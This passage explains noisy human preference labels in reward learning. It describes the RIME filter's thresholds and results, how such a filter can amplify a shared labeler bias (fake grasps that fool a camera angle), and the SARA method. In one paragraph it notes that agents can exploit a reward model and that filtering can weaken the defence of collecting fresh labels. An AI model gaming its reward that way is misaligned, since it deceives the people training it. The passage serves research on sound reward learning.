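| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Training had a clear effect when people stayed in the same game. The effect carried over to a new game for people trained on return, but not for those trained on regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game was too tiring, and the regret group reported more trouble staying focused. Their answers may also have had less room to improve, because people tended to judge by regret even without training.

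Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effect is less predictable. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider expected outcomes, but it significantly shifted their answers toward regret.

People trained to judge clips by return followed that rule more closely than untrained people, but their labels produced worse rewards. The researchers attribute this to the return formula, which can leave important parts of the reward undetermined. Training people to ignore what happens after a clip can also remove useful information from their labels, such as whether a van is heading for its destination.

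### Filtering out labels that look wrong

Once the labels are in, researchers can still try to find the bad ones. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. A label that strongly contradicts the network's prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong. Their method works as follows:

1. Before any labeling, the agent explores, and the reward model learns to predict how unusual each situation is. This "warm start" gives the model a better starting point than random values.
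2. After people label some pairs, the program calculates the loss for each choice.
3. The program keeps labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
4. It reverses labels whose loss is above 6.9, which means the model gave them a chance of less than 1 in 1,000.
5. It ignores the labels in between and trains the reward model on the rest. It repeats the sorting at each training step, so an ignored label can return later.

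The lower threshold is

−log ρ + ρ/2 + β × (standard deviation of the losses)

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels that the program trusted at the last update. The first two terms come from a short argument. If the model's loss on every correct label is at most ρ, it gives each correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ). The wrong answer then has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so its loss is at least about −log ρ + ρ/2. The last term adds some tolerance for unfamiliar behaviour, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training.

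If ρ is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.2 at the start of training to 2.2 at the end. The table shows what happens at the end of training when a labeler chooses clip B but the model favours clip A.

| Model's lead for A | Loss for the label B | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | Keep |
| 3 | 3.0 | Ignore |
| 5 | 5.0 | Ignore |
| 8 | 8.0 | Change to A |

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, using simulated labelers. These are average scores on the two-legged walking task:

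| Simulated labeler | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 877 | 959 |
| Calls close pairs ties | 931 | 955 |
| Skips pairs of poor clips | 904 | 951 |
| Gives late steps more weight | 763 | 952 |
| Reverses 30% of answers at random | 431 | 741 |

RIME helped most with random errors. It also did well with recency weighting, which matters less in a repetitive task like walking. On a four-legged walking task, the difference with recency weighting was small compared with the variation between runs.

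The warm start and the filter worked best together. With 30% random errors on the two-legged task, they scored 741 together, compared with 483 for the warm start alone and 457 for the filter alone. A much simpler filter, which drops up to 30% of the labels with the highest losses, scored 572.

Filtering does not remove the need for more labels. At the same error rate, RIME scored 493 with 500 labels and 741 with 1,000. On a button-pressing task, its success rate rose from 39% with 10,000 labels to 80% with 20,000, though few projects could collect that many from people.

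Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with labels from five students who knew nothing about robotics. They told the students only that a simulated hopper should learn to do backflips. RIME used 100 of their labels to train an agent that did several backflips in a row, and it clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a hand-written reward for backflips. If these disagreements had all been random errors, the 100 labels would have been worth only about four error-free ones for closely matched clips. More likely, many of them involved near-ties or reflected a different idea of a good backflip. After all, OpenAI's researchers had found that people's judgments produced a more elegant backflip than their own formula did.

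### How a filter can make a bias worse

When most labelers share a bias, RIME can discard the correct labels as well as keeping the wrong ones.

Suppose 100 people compare a real grasp with a fake one, and the camera angle leads 90 of them to choose the fake. The reward model learns to give that answer a probability of 90%. With a threshold of 2.2, the filter then treats the labels like this:

| Model's probability that people choose the fake | Loss for the 90 wrong labels | Loss for the 10 correct labels | Treatment of the correct labels |
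|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.3 | Ignore |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.6 | Ignore |
| 99.95% | 0.0005 | 7.6 | Reverse |

Once the program ignores the ten correct labels, the remaining labels all favor the fake grasp, so the model becomes more confident in it. If the model becomes confident enough, the program reverses the ten labels and counts them as further evidence for the fake grasp. Without the filter, those ten labels would have limited the fake grasp's lead to about 2.2.

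Correct labels about new behaviour can also look wrong. Suppose a reward model has learned from many clips that faster driving is better, and it scores a fast car 4 points higher than a slow one. In a new clip, the fast car hits a cyclist, and the labeler chooses the slow car. That label has a loss of 4.0, so RIME ignores it. If RIME ignores every such label, the reward model can't learn that hitting cyclists is bad.

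This weakens the main defence against agents that exploit a reward model, which is to collect fresh labels on their current behaviour. Those labels are useful because they contradict the model. They may also arrive late in training, when β is low and the filter is strictest. A sudden batch of surprising labels would raise the standard deviation, and so the threshold, but a few scattered ones would not.

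These problems help explain why methods without RIME's protection often beat it when Li and colleagues made errors depend on the clips. It would be safer to send the pairs that the filter flags to another labeler, with a different camera angle. If the filter flags 10% of the labels, this requires 10% more answers. The second answer could recover correct labels that the filter would otherwise discard, but this check would still miss biased labels that agree with the model's predictions.

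### Learning from all the preferred clips together

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* presents SARA, a method that puts all the clips people preferred in one group and all the rejected clips in another. A neural network learns to summarize random subsets of each group so that summaries from the same group are similar and those from different groups are not. The subsets change throughout training, so no single mislabeled clip has much influence, even though SARA doesn't try to identify individual mistakes. The agent's reward at each step is the similarity between its behaviour so far and the summary of all the preferred clips.

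The researchers tested SARA on human labels for six simulated tasks, first as collected and then with 20% of the clear choices reversed at random. The table shows each method's average score across the six tasks. *Preference Transformer* is the reward model that learns how much weight to give each step, and its filtered version drops the labels with the highest losses, up to 30% of all labels. Direct preference-based policy optimization trains the policy without a reward model.

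| Method | Labels as collected | With 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SARA | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| *Preference Transformer* | 76.8 | 67.0 |
| *Preference Transformer*, filtered | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| Direct preference-based policy optimization | 69.5 | 55.3 |

SARA performed very well when the researchers added random errors to the labels, and its advantage is clearest there. On the labels as people gave them, it scored only one point higher than *Preference Transformer*, and scores on some tasks varied widely between runs. The researchers did not test it against systematic bias. If people often mistake fake grasps for real ones, many fake grasps will end up in the preferred group, and SARA will reward behaviour that resembles them.

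Separating the pairs also loses information. A clip of a robot stumbling may go into the preferred group because it beat a clip of a robot falling over, while a clip of a good walk may go into the rejected group because it lost to an excellent one. Ordinary reward models can use the comparisons to rank all four clips, but SARA receives only each clip's group.

The network's summaries could also help researchers choose clips to check. In people's labels for a hopping task, some clips resembled neither the preferred group nor the rejected group. These clips had low task scores, though people had preferred some of them. The researchers suggest removing such clips before using the rest as examples for an agent to imitate. Showing them to a second person before removing them would require only a few extra answers and might reveal whether the original labeler made a mistake or valued something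 the task score doesn't measure.
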